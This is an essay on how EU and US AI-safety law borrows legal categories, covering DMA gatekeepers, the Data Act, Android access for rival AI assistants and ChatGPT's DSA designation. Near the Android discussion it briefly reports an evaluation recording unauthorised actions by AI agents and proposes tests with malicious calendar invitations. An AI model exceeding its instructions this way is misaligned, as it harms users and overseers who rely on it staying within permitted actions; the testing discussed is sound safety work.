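# Legal Categories Borrowed from One Law for Another: Gatekeepers, Very Large Platforms and Frontier Models in AI Safety Regulation

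## How legal categories work and how one law borrows them from another

A legal category is a class of people, companies, things or activities that a law singles out for special treatment, such as minors, banks, employers or prescription drugs. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States who want to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence have to decide which companies and models their rules should cover, and they have often borrowed categories written for other problems. "Systemic risk" came from banking supervision, and the EU's class of "high-risk" AI systems grew out of product safety law. American officials have applied export controls, a tool for keeping weapons and sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to AI models. Borrowing saves drafting time, and companies and courts already have some experience with the old category. But a category designed around one harm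 may cover the wrong companies when lawmakers use it to address another.

Most legal categories have four parts. The first is a label, such as "very large online platform" in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services and their content. The second is a trigger, the test for whether the label applies. For very large online platforms, the trigger is an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The third is a set of duties, such as assessing risks and paying for independent audits. The fourth is a way of deciding who meets the trigger. The European Commission formally designates very large online platforms. Under other laws, a court decides, or the company assesses its own status and a regulator checks it later.

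A legal category's label, trigger and duties are easy to separate. A legislature can keep a label and rewrite the trigger, or borrow a trigger and attach new duties to it. Many of the problems with borrowed categories arise because lawmakers take the part they need without the other parts that made it work.

### Proxies and their errors

A trigger is usually a proxy, meaning something lawmakers can count that usually goes along with what worries them. Licensing offices cannot measure how careful a teenager will be at the wheel, so lawmakers use age instead. Similarly, the number of users can stand in for a website's influence on public debate, which regulators cannot measure directly.

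The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer built a theory of rules on the gap between a proxy and the worry behind it. *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) sets out the theory at book length, and *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives a short version. Schauer treats every rule as a generalisation with a reason behind it, which he calls its "background justification". For example, the rule that only people of sixteen and over may drive rests on the aim that only responsible people should drive. The generalisation is true of most people and false of some. The rule is over-inclusive because it restricts people who do not pose the harm, such as a careful fifteen-year-old, and under-inclusive because it misses people who do, such as a reckless forty-year-old.

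A rule can be over- or under-inclusive without its drafters having made a mistake. Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book, stresses that Schauer does not consider such rules defective; a counterexample only raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. Any rule that covers classes rather than single cases will have some counterexamples. Their number and seriousness matter, as does what the people who apply the rule do about them.

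When a rule fits a case badly, officials can treat it as a rule of thumb and decide the case by the rule's justification, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. Or they can follow the rule anyway. For Schauer, only officials who do this have a rule in the full sense, a generalisation that is "entrenched" because it applies even when the reasons behind it do not support the result. Real legal systems lie on a continuum between these two approaches. Officials who decide each case on its merits, but count the value of having a stable rule among those merits, fall partway along it.

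The usual reasons given for following a rule even when its result is known to be wrong are certainty and predictability. Schauer thinks these tend to be overstated and emphasises power instead, because a rule settles who decides. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour decides only how fast the car was going, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what is safe. Similarly, legislators who write a number into an AI statute keep the judgement about danger for themselves, whereas those who write "serious risk" leave it to a regulator.

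Power also explains why over-inclusion is easier to correct than under-inclusion. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. The doorman can correct an over-inclusion by admitting a well-behaved guide dog, and hardly anyone would think he had overstepped. But if he corrects an under-inclusion by turning away bears and pigs under the same rule, he seems to be making new law. An old maxim of interpretation, that to mention one thing is to exclude others, supports the same asymmetry, since the legislature may have left the bears out on purpose. Schauer cautions that the asymmetry depends on thinking that a wrongful use of official power is worse than a wrongful failure to use it, and one could think the opposite. That opposite view gains some force where the missed case could be a catastrophe, but a regulator bound by a fixed definition still cannot act on it.

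Schauer notes that even a rule that fits its justification perfectly may later misfire in circumstances that nobody imagined when it was written. A borrowed category may fit badly from the start, because the drafters of the original law chose the proxy with a different harm in mind.

### Five ways to borrow

The most explicit way to borrow a category is by cross-reference. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy (Federal Register, 2025) gives artificial intelligence "the meaning set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)", a section of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by humans. A cross-reference may be dynamic, so that amendments to the source also apply to the borrowing law, or static, so that the borrowing law keeps the old wording. A dynamic reference keeps the two laws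 consistent, but people who amend the source for their own reasons then also change, perhaps without noticing, who falls under the other law. A static reference avoids this but may leave the borrowing law with a definition that the source no longer uses.

Drafters can also copy a law's wording without keeping a link to that law. When the United Kingdom implemented a 1993 EU directive on unfair consumer contracts, its 1994 regulations reproduced the directive's test, under which a term is unfair if it upsets the balance between the parties "contrary to the requirement of good faith". Readers in two legal traditions then interpreted the same words, with consequences described below.

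Sometimes a law borrows only a number, as when state legislators adopted a threshold of 10^26 training operations from a 2023 presidential order on AI. The number looks just as exact in the new law, but the law may not carry over the reasons for choosing it or the procedure for revising it. The number also does not specify what to count, so two laws with the same threshold can cover different models if only one includes the computing power a developer uses for later improvements.

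A legal label can also change without changing what the law covers. President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the scope of federal law stays the same unless Congress amends the statutes.

The last way is for an official or a court to apply an old category to something new, without any new drafting, as when a regulator has to decide whether a chatbot that looks things up on the web is a search engine. In the United States, prosecutors once charged a fisherman under a statute against destroying records and other "tangible objects", because he had got rid of fish that were evidence against him. A plurality of the Supreme Court conceded, in a line that *Polysemy and the Law* (2023) quotes, that a fish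 "is no doubt an object that is tangible", but still held that it was not a tangible object under that statute. The statute's purpose favoured the fisherman, even though the everyday meaning of its words favoured the prosecutors.

### Does the meaning come along with the word?

The fish case involves an old dispute. In 1933 the American legal scholar Walter Wheeler Cook, in *"Substance" and "Procedure" in the Conflict of Laws*, examined a problem that judges face when a lawsuit has ties to more than one state. By convention a court follows its own rules of procedure but may have to apply another state's law on the substance of the case, so it must decide whether a deadline for suing, or the burden of proof, counts as substance or procedure. Judges tended to follow the classification in earlier cases, which had often drawn the distinction for a quite different purpose. Cook thought this was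 a mistake, because where the line falls should depend on why the court is drawing it. He wrote that the habit of assuming that a word has the same scope in every rule has "all the tenacity of original sin".

American courts nevertheless start from the opposite presumption. The leading case involved a scrap collector named Morissette, who in December 1948 took three tons of rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice bombing range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He openly told investigators what he had done and said he had thought the casings were abandoned. Prosecutors charged him under a statute against anyone who "embezzles, steals, purloins, or knowingly converts" government property. To convert, in law, is to treat another's property as one's own. The statute did not mention criminal intent, so the trial judge did not let the jury consider Morissette's belief, and an appeals court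 upheld the conviction.

In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Jackson reasoned that judges had long required a guilty mind for theft, and that when Congress "borrows terms of art" with centuries of practice behind them, "it presumably knows and adopts the cluster of ideas" that came with each word. The old requirement therefore stood even though Congress had not mentioned intent. Jackson contrasted theft with offences that legislatures had invented for an industrial society, such as selling adulterated food. If a statute creating one of those offences did not mention intent, prosecutors might not need to prove it.

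The presumption is still good law. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), a case about the meaning of extortion, the U.S. Supreme Court called it "settled" and quoted Jackson's passage in full. In Jackson's wording, the presumption gives way where Congress has "otherwise instructed", so an express definition defeats it. It also applies only to words that already had a technical legal meaning. In *United States v. Turley* (1957), on a car-theft statute, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a lower court's view that "stolen" is not a word of art, and read the word broadly. "Converts" did have a technical meaning, so in *Chappell v. United States* an appeals court limited the word to its traditional objects, goods and other personal property.

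Cook and Jackson disagree less than they seem to. Theft from the government is still theft, so the borrowed word's old meaning suited Morissette's case. Cook's warning matters when a word is borrowed for a different purpose. Lawmakers also sometimes change a word's meaning deliberately. Hemel's *Polysemy and the Law*, the article with the fish case, studies words that have several related meanings and argues that lawmakers may give a familiar term an unfamiliar legal sense to advance public or private interests. One of its examples is the verb "take" in the American Endangered Species Act, which the Supreme Court read to include serious damage to an animal's habitat.

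The presumption offers little help in AI law. "Frontier model" and "very large online platform" do not have centuries of practice behind them, and most of the borrowed categories come with express definitions that settle what the text covers. Those definitions can still leave open whether a category suits its new purpose.

### Transplants and irritants

The Court in *Sekhar* added, quoting the judge Felix Frankfurter, that a word obviously transplanted from another legal source "brings the old soil with it". Comparative lawyers, who study the laws of different countries, have argued for half a century about how much a borrowed rule carries over from its original setting. The modern debate took shape around *Legal Transplants* (1974), by the Scottish legal historian Alan Watson. As Graziadei recounts in a chapter for an Oxford handbook, the book made borrowing between legal systems a major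 subject of the field. Watson argued that borrowing is the main source of legal change. He reasoned that lawyers need authority to argue from, so they would rather adopt an existing rule from elsewhere than invent one, and that rules have moved successfully between societies with little else in common. On this view, how well a rule fits its new surroundings matters much less than people think.

The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner partly disagreed. In *Legal Irritants* (1998), he argued that "transplant" is a misleading metaphor because it suggests that the organ stays the same and that the body either accepts or rejects it. He proposed "irritant" instead, because an imported rule disturbs the law that receives it, and both the rule and its surroundings change. His test case was the good-faith clause in the British regulations of 1994. German courts and professors had spent most of a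 century turning good faith into an elaborate doctrine, with separate headings for adding duties to a contract, limiting rights under it and rewriting it when circumstances change. Teubner expected English judges instead to work out what good faith requires in one kind of relationship at a time, such as between landlord and tenant or carrier and shipper, so that a measure meant to unify European contract law would produce a new difference.

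This was a forecast, which Teubner made four years after the regulations as a guess from impressions of English contract law. Teubner's account of when borrowing goes wrong is more useful here. A rule moves fairly easily when law is only loosely connected to the activity it governs. But when law is tightly bound to, for instance, a country's politics, its economy or a technology, that activity follows its own logic and does not respond to an imported rule unless something in it changes too. Watson's evidence comes mostly from private law, such as contracts and property. Teubner cites William Ewald's studies of the American Revolution, which roughly support Watson on private law but contradict Watson on public law, where political upheaval did change the rules.

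AI safety law is public law, and it is about as closely tied to a fast-moving industry as law can be, so Watson's optimism about legal borrowing has the least support here. The analogy is loose in one respect, because Watson and Teubner wrote about rules that cross national borders, while a category that moves from EU platform law to EU AI law keeps the same courts and legal style. The industry and the harm change, and often the regulator does too.

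### Four questions for a borrowed category

Four questions follow from all this. No statute or textbook sets them out in this form, but they can be put to any borrowed category:

1. What harm did the original drafters build the category to track?
2. Does its trigger track the new harm?
3. Do its duties address that harm?
4. Who can update it, and how quickly?

Suppose a legislature worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks borrows the 45-million-user test from EU platform law, along with the duties attached to it, and applies both to AI services. One company runs a chatbot that suggests recipes to 60 million people a month. Another has 200 customers for a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks.

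The drafters of the user test were thinking of influence over public debate, a harm that grows with the size of the audience. If the recipe chatbot began to advise people on how to vote, its 60 million users would be a good reason to watch it. Damage from hacking depends on what a model can do and who is using it, and one customer out of 200 could shut down a hospital. The user test therefore covers the harmless chatbot but not the dangerous model, because the threshold is 225,000 times the model's 200 customers.

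Lowering the user threshold does not help, because the fault lies in counting users at all. Any threshold low enough to cover a service with 200 customers also covers the recipe chatbot and nearly every other AI product on sale.

The duties would also fit poorly. If they consisted of keeping a public archive of advertisements and assessing effects on elections, the hacking company could quickly comply with both, and its customers could go on as before. Useful duties would include testing the model's abilities before release, checking who the customers are, and guarding the model against theft.

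The answer to the fourth question depends on how the legislature wrote the law. If the law lets the regulator grant exemptions, the regulator can exempt the recipe chatbot. It cannot extend the law to the hacking model, because the threshold is 45 million users and the company has 200. To cover that model, the legislature would have to amend the law to include a different kind of trigger, such as a model's measured skill at breaking into computer systems.

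## Gatekeeper: from competition law to data access and AI services

The Digital Markets Act is a competition law. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, together with the Digital Services Act, because a few very large platforms could set the terms for everyone who depended on them. A developer who can reach iPhone owners only through Apple's App Store, for example, has little choice but to accept Apple's conditions. Ordinary competition law deals with such conduct one case at a time, usually after the damage is done. The new law instead imposes a fixed list of duties in advance on "gatekeepers", its term for companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers.

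The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the first report on how the Act is working, sets out the Act's two main aims, neither of which concerns dangerous technology. Contestability is the ability of other companies to overcome barriers to entry and challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of their products. Fairness concerns the imbalance that lets a gatekeeper take a disproportionate advantage from businesses that rely on it.

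### The test

A company can become a gatekeeper only if it provides a "core platform service". Article 2 of the Act lists ten kinds: online intermediation services (such as app stores and marketplaces), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing, and online advertising by a company that offers any of the others. Article 3 sets three qualitative criteria and pairs each with numerical thresholds. A company that reaches all the thresholds is presumed to meet the criteria.

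| Criterion | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | Annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and at least 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in the last financial year |
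| Entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets the Act's size thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The decision names the company and the services that act as gateways, and most of the Act's duties apply only to those services. By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven companies for 23 services: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

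The thresholds are proxies, so the Act lets the Commission designate a company that falls below them or decline to designate one that exceeds them. A company above the thresholds can argue that, exceptionally, it still does not meet the criteria. Alphabet and Microsoft did this successfully for Gmail and Outlook.com. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanies the review, the Commission accepted that both email services run on open standards and are not an important gateway between businesses and their customers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, argued unsuccessfully that its high market value came mostly from China, and the EU's General Court upheld its designation in July 2024.

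Article 3(8) of the Digital Markets Act lets the Commission designate a company that falls short of the numerical thresholds, after a market investigation. The Commission weighs factors such as the company's size, network effects, how hard it is for customers to switch and how the company's businesses reinforce one another. It used this route in April 2024 for Apple's iPadOS, which had eleven times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users.

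Cloud computing shows why the Commission needs a way to designate services that miss the thresholds. Institutions rather than individuals often buy cloud services, so the number of end users can fall below 45 million. Yet three American providers hold more than 65 percent of the EU market, according to Kirkwood's *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026). In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into the two largest, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Its press release of 25 June 2026, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, gave the preliminary view that both were gateways despite missing the thresholds, partly because the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud provider.

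On 8 December 2026 the Commission confirmed the designations, the first for cloud computing, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, bulut bilişim hizmetlerinde Amazon ve Microsoft'u "eşik bekçisi" olarak belirledi* (2026). The companies have six months to comply. A third investigation, into whether the Act's duties suit cloud services, is due to finish in May 2027. By the end of the compliance period, the Commission will have taken almost nineteen months from the opening of the investigations to bring two companies under existing rules. That may be tolerable in a market whose leaders have kept their positions for nearly two decades, but it would be slow for a hazard created by a new AI model.

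Even through an investigation, the Commission can designate only services on the list of ten. Adding a new kind of service requires an amendment by the European Parliament and the member states.

### The bar in the Data Act

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, uses the gatekeeper category to decide who may not receive data. The Act gives people and businesses a right to the data generated by their connected products, such as cars, farm machinery and fitness watches. Under Article 5, they can also have the manufacturer send the data to a third party, such as an independent garage that needs a car's fault records. A gatekeeper may not receive the data from the manufacturer in this way or from the user, and it may not offer the user money or other rewards for it. Article 6 also forbids the third party to pass the data on to a gatekeeper.

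The Data Act defines the companies it excludes as those designated under Article 3 of the Digital Markets Act. Competition officials therefore change who can receive data from cars and tractors whenever they designate a new company or remove one.

The cross-reference carries over only part of the original category, however. The Digital Markets Act designates a company as a gatekeeper for a specific service, but the Data Act's bar applies to the whole company. Booking, for example, is a gatekeeper because of its hotel-booking site, so the Data Act prevents it from receiving data from a farmer's tractor.

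The drafters justified the bar in the Data Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. They reasoned that gatekeepers already have an unrivalled ability to acquire data, so they do not need a right created to help smaller firms compete, and manufacturers should not have to supply them with data. This reasoning has considerable merit. The Commission's staff working document lists the accumulation and combination of personal data among the structural problems that the Digital Markets Act was meant to address, so the Data Act uses the borrowed category against a harm close to the original one.

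The main objection is that the bar takes a choice away from the user and leaves it with the manufacturer. A user who wants Google to analyse the data from a home heating system cannot have the manufacturer send it, but the manufacturer can still supply the same data to Google under a voluntary contract.

Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act already provides a milder remedy by forbidding gatekeepers to combine personal data across services without consent. According to the staff working document, more than 45 percent of users refuse consent for some gatekeepers, and refusals reach 90 percent on some consent screens. Those figures suggest that many people will protect their data when they get a real choice, but they do not show how people would respond if a gatekeeper offered a free service in return for it, which is what worried the drafters.

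A similar dispute has followed the proposed regulation on financial data access, which would require banks, insurers and other financial firms to share customers' data with companies that the customers choose. The Commission's proposal of June 2023 did not exclude gatekeepers. The Parliament and the member states then sought to restrict them, and in 2025 Germany pressed for a complete ban. Supporters argue that a company which already knows what people search for and buy should not also get data on their savings and loans, and that European financial firms could not match the combined data. The technology industry replies that a ban would protect banks from the competitors most able to challenge them. Which side is right depends largely on whether rules against combining data can be enforced, because if they can, a ban mostly protects the banks.

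The bar on directing data to gatekeepers would be poorly targeted as a measure against dangerous AI. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is not a gatekeeper, so a user may direct data from a connected product to it but not to Google, regardless of what either company's models can do with the data.

### The 2026 review and the position of AI assistants

The Commission published its review on 28 April 2026 and concluded that the Digital Markets Act "remains fit for purpose and does not need to be revised". It named AI and cloud computing as areas for particular attention but did not propose adding generative AI to the list of core platform services.

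In the consultation before the review, many respondents thought the existing rules would be enough if the Commission enforced them strictly. Many others wanted amendments, such as a new category for AI models and chatbots, or a definition of search engine that expressly includes AI services. A smaller group, including the gatekeepers, advised caution, arguing that the sector was young and competitive.

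The Commission mostly sided with the first camp. When a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service, the duties for that service already apply, so Alphabet must ensure that AI-written summaries in Google Search comply. Microsoft has let users set the Copilot key on its keyboards, which opens its own AI assistant, to open other assistants instead. For conduct outside the Act's duties, the Commission relies on ordinary competition law, as in its investigation of a Meta policy that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp.

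A stand-alone assistant could come under the Act as a virtual assistant. The Act defines this as software that processes written, spoken or other requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that books a taxi through another company's app fits this definition well, but one that only answers questions falls outside it. When the review appeared, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant above the thresholds, but the Commission said it would assess whether some AI services should be designated under this heading. It also kept open a further investigation into whether AI needs its own category.

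OpenAI is the obvious candidate among companies that are not yet gatekeepers. Investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025, far above the test's €75 billion threshold. The user thresholds are harder to meet. OpenAI would need 45 million end users and 10,000 business users in the EU, three years running, and for a virtual assistant the Act's annex counts as business users the developers who make their software available through it. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and gained the ability to act in other companies' apps gradually after that. The Commission could instead designate OpenAI through a market investigation, because the Act's qualitative criterion also covers a company that will foreseeably become entrenched. In that case it could impose only some of the duties. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the Digital Services Act does not determine whether OpenAI is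 a gatekeeper, since the two laws have separate procedures.

For now the law helps OpenAI as a challenger to the gatekeepers. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must share anonymised search data with competitors. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that AI chatbots with search functions are eligible to receive this data.

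Designation would change OpenAI's position as a competitor but would do little about the dangers of its models. OpenAI would have to let users move their data elsewhere and give rivals access to features that its assistant controls. No duty in the Act would require it to test its models for dangerous abilities or guard them against theft. User numbers would miss the danger, as with the hacking model in the earlier example, and the three-year condition would add a delay. The drafters included that condition because market power matters most when it lasts, but a dangerous model could do its worst damage in its first month. (The EU's AI Act uses the figure of 10,000 business users, without the three years, as one sign that a model poses systemic risk.)

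### Opening Android to rival assistants

The duty with the most direct effect on AI security is in Article 6(7), which requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the same operating-system features that its own services use. The Commission decided on 16 July 2026 how this applies to Google's Android, which runs on about 60 percent of European users' phones. It acted on competition grounds because Gemini, Google's assistant, could respond to a spoken command, read information across apps and act inside them, while rival assistants mostly could not. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, had called the draft measures "substantive and well-targeted".

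The decision covers eleven features. The European Commission's Q&A, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, groups them by what an assistant needs to do: start up when the user calls it, understand the user's situation, take actions, and use the phone's computing resources. One of the features, screen automation, lets an assistant operate other apps in a hidden window by imitating the user's taps and typing. Google has to open most of the features by 1 August 2027.

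An assistant with such access can read private messages, place orders and send emails. Google argues that the decision will expose people to fraud. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026), published on the day of the decision, reported Google's warning that deep permissions for outside apps would bypass safety protections built into the hardware. Google later described the loopholes as "a gift to scammers", who already trick vulnerable users into handing over access. It also quoted a security executive, Ashwini Rao, on consent fatigue, people's tendency to approve whatever appears on the screen after many requests. According to MLex's *Google warns of privacy threats* (2026), Google wants itself and the phone makers to keep vetting access to microphones, cameras, screens and device controls.

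Google has a commercial interest in these warnings, since every restriction on rivals helps Gemini. Supporters of opening phones to rivals also argue that it can improve security. Small companies and civil society groups told the Commission during the review that outside experts can audit open standards but not one company's private interfaces. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, notes that a rival might process data on the phone or collect less of it, and that a user who distrusts Google currently has no alternative. But Bologa also insists that a self-interested objection can be correct.

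The Commission accepted part of Google's case. For five features, including screen automation, Google may set objective and non-discriminatory eligibility conditions, and Google or an independent body will certify the assistants that meet them. Google's own services must meet the same conditions, so opening Android also subjects Gemini to a security standard. Six features, including the continuous stream of data from the microphone, camera and screen, require no certification. Google asked to restrict these as well, but the Commission declined, reasoning that rivals need only the access Google's own services have. User consent and the EU's privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply. Bologa objects that a person may understand why an assistant has to listen to a conversation and still be unable to judge whether it will keep the recording safe.

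Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, criticizes the certification scheme from the opposite direction, arguing that it hands back to Google some of the control over competitors that the Act was supposed to remove. Google will write the detailed conditions and approve the other certifiers. It can also suspend an assistant when it has evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm. Some conditions are hard for a regulator to check, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks of software acting on its own.

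The same analysis finds the decision hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier one on Apple. Article 6(7) permits strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the "integrity" of the operating system. In the Apple decision the Commission read this narrowly, because legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity and the protection of users' data as further justifications. But the conditions it now allows Google to set are largely about security. The more likely explanation, according to *Keeping the Gate*, is that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than the headphones and watches at issue in the Apple case. If so, competition officials are working out safety rules for AI agents under an exception to a market-access duty, and relying on the dominant company to fill in the details.

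Nobody can yet say from experience who is right about Android, because the features are not open. Bologa points to evidence that the underlying concern is real. In a 2026 cyber evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents on the live internet. The testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards and identified no resulting harm, so the figure cannot be applied to ordinary phone assistants. The evaluation does show that agents may exceed their instructions whoever makes them, so keeping rivals off Android would not make Gemini safe.

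Google has appealed to the General Court on privacy and security grounds (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*), but it must still publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027. Bologa suggests testing every assistant, including Google's, with a malicious calendar invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service and a permission the user has withdrawn. These tests would address the danger much more directly than anything in the gatekeeper test. Under the present decision, however, Google could require them only for the five restricted features, and an app that wants a live microphone feed will not need a certificate.

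## Very large online platform and search engine: ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act both use a figure of 45 million monthly users in the EU, but for different purposes. In the Digital Services Act, the figure is a proxy for how much a service could harm the public through the content people find there, such as terrorist videos, fraudulent advertisements or false claims about how to vote.

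The Act covers intermediaries, companies that transmit or store information for others, and their duties grow with their role in public life. Internet providers have few duties, while online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, have many more. The heaviest duties fall on "very large" online platforms and search engines. The European Commission supervises these itself, together with an authority in the member state where the company has its European base. By the end of August 2026, the Commission had designated 28 such services, including Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search.

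### Why a tenth of the population

The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) states in its recitals that once a service reaches a significant share of the population, its risks may have a disproportionate impact in the Union. The Act treats a tenth as a significant share, and the Commission can adjust the threshold as the population changes.

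Reach is a good proxy for this kind of harm. A false rumour that polling stations have moved does more damage the more voters see it. The companies behind large services also decide, through their ranking and recommendation software, what tens of millions of people see, so one poor design choice affects all of them. User numbers are easy to collect, because platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. A high threshold also spares smaller companies the cost of compliance. Estimates of that cost for a single large platform run from $150 million to €260 million a year, according to Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

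The Act has no equivalent of the qualitative criteria for gatekeepers. The Commission cannot designate a small service that it considers dangerous, and a company above the user threshold cannot avoid designation by showing that its service is harmless. Amazon argued in court that online marketplaces do not pose the risks the legislators had in mind, but the EU's General Court dismissed its case in November 2025.

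Designation therefore depends on the user count, which the companies supply themselves. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes the figures without endorsing the companies' counting methods. Roblox, a gaming platform, qualified in August 2026 with 46.6 million users, and a slightly stricter method could have put it below the threshold.

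### What a designated company must do

The central duties are in Articles 34 and 35. Every year, a designated company must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design of its service, from its functioning or from the way people use it. The Act gives a list in place of a definition:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including the freedom and pluralism of the media;
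- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

The company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, for example by redesigning a feature or checking users' ages. Before launching a new feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks, it must also assess that feature.

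Several other duties let outsiders check the company's work. An independent auditor examines its compliance every year. Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to any publicly accessible data on the service (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The company must keep a public archive of advertisements that records who paid for each one, whom it targeted and how many people it reached, and must keep each entry up for a year after the advertisement last ran. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

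Enforcement is slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings five months later, and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products.

### How ChatGPT reached the top tier

OpenAI launched web search in ChatGPT in October 2024 and reported its EU user numbers, as the Act requires. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million users at the end of that month and a monthly average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just under the Act's threshold of 45 million. Six months later the average was 120.4 million, more than two and a half times the threshold.

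OpenAI published that number on 22 October 2025, but the threshold applies only to platforms and search engines, and it was unclear whether ChatGPT was either. According to Euronews (2025), a Commission spokesperson told reporters the same day that ChatGPT "could potentially be in the scope" of the Act and that the Commission had to analyse such services case by case. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that officials hoped to finish the analysis in the first quarter of 2026. They were still working on it in late April, when OpenAI announced a new average of about 159 million.

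On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, on the basis of its 159.1 million users. It is the first AI chatbot in the Act's top tier and the third search engine, after Google Search with 364 million users and Microsoft's Bing with 119 million. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets the start of the extra duties at four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Press reports differ on the date. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November, and PPC Land gives the end of December.

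By then, more than fourteen months will have passed since OpenAI first reported a number above the threshold. The audience has kept growing, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives a figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

### Is a service that writes answers a search engine?

Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter a query on any subject to search, "in principle, all websites", and that "returns results in any format". The Commission published a two-sentence explanation for putting ChatGPT in this class, which Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* reproduces. The Commission reasons that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

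Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, had argued six months earlier that ChatGPT's web search fits the DSA's definition of a search engine. When it searches, ChatGPT uses outside search providers and returns a summary with links to live sites. It differs from an older search engine mainly in the form of its answer, and the definition accepts any form. Publishers can keep their sites out of ChatGPT's results, but they can do the same with Google, and the words "in principle" in the definition allow for such gaps. Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries above their links and are still search engines. Lorente and Gardhouse also rely on recital 119 of the AI Act, where the EU's legislators described a chatbot that searches the web and merges what it finds into a single answer as one way of providing a search engine.

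Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi argue from the Act's purpose, which is to reduce risks to the public. A misleading answer about a vaccine can do the same harm whether the user reads it on a linked page or in a chatbot's summary. They also note that when the Commission fined the social network X in December 2025, it looked past formal classification to decide who counted as the provider of the service.

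Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, argues in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the main difficulty is that the Act applies only to intermediaries, which are supposed to be neutral towards other people's content. Google Search mostly points to pages others wrote, whereas ChatGPT writes its own text, which is closer to what an editor does. Bassini accepts that the phrase "any format" may answer the objection, but notes that legislators fixed these categories in 2022, before generative AI became an important source of information.

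A hosting service is an intermediary service that stores what its users provide. Lorente and Gardhouse report a 2023 argument by Hacker, Engel and Mauer that a language model cannot be a host because the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse answer that users do provide their prompts and the customised versions of ChatGPT that they build and share, and that OpenAI stores both at their request. That may be enough for the legal classification, but it explains the danger less well, because most of the harms that Lorente and Gardhouse go on to describe, such as criminal instructions and bad medical advice, come from the model's answers.

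The objection would also disqualify Google Search if an uncertain place among the intermediaries were enough to exclude a service. Scholars have never agreed on which kind of intermediary an ordinary search engine is, and the Council of the EU proposed settling the question in the text of the Act, but its proposal failed.

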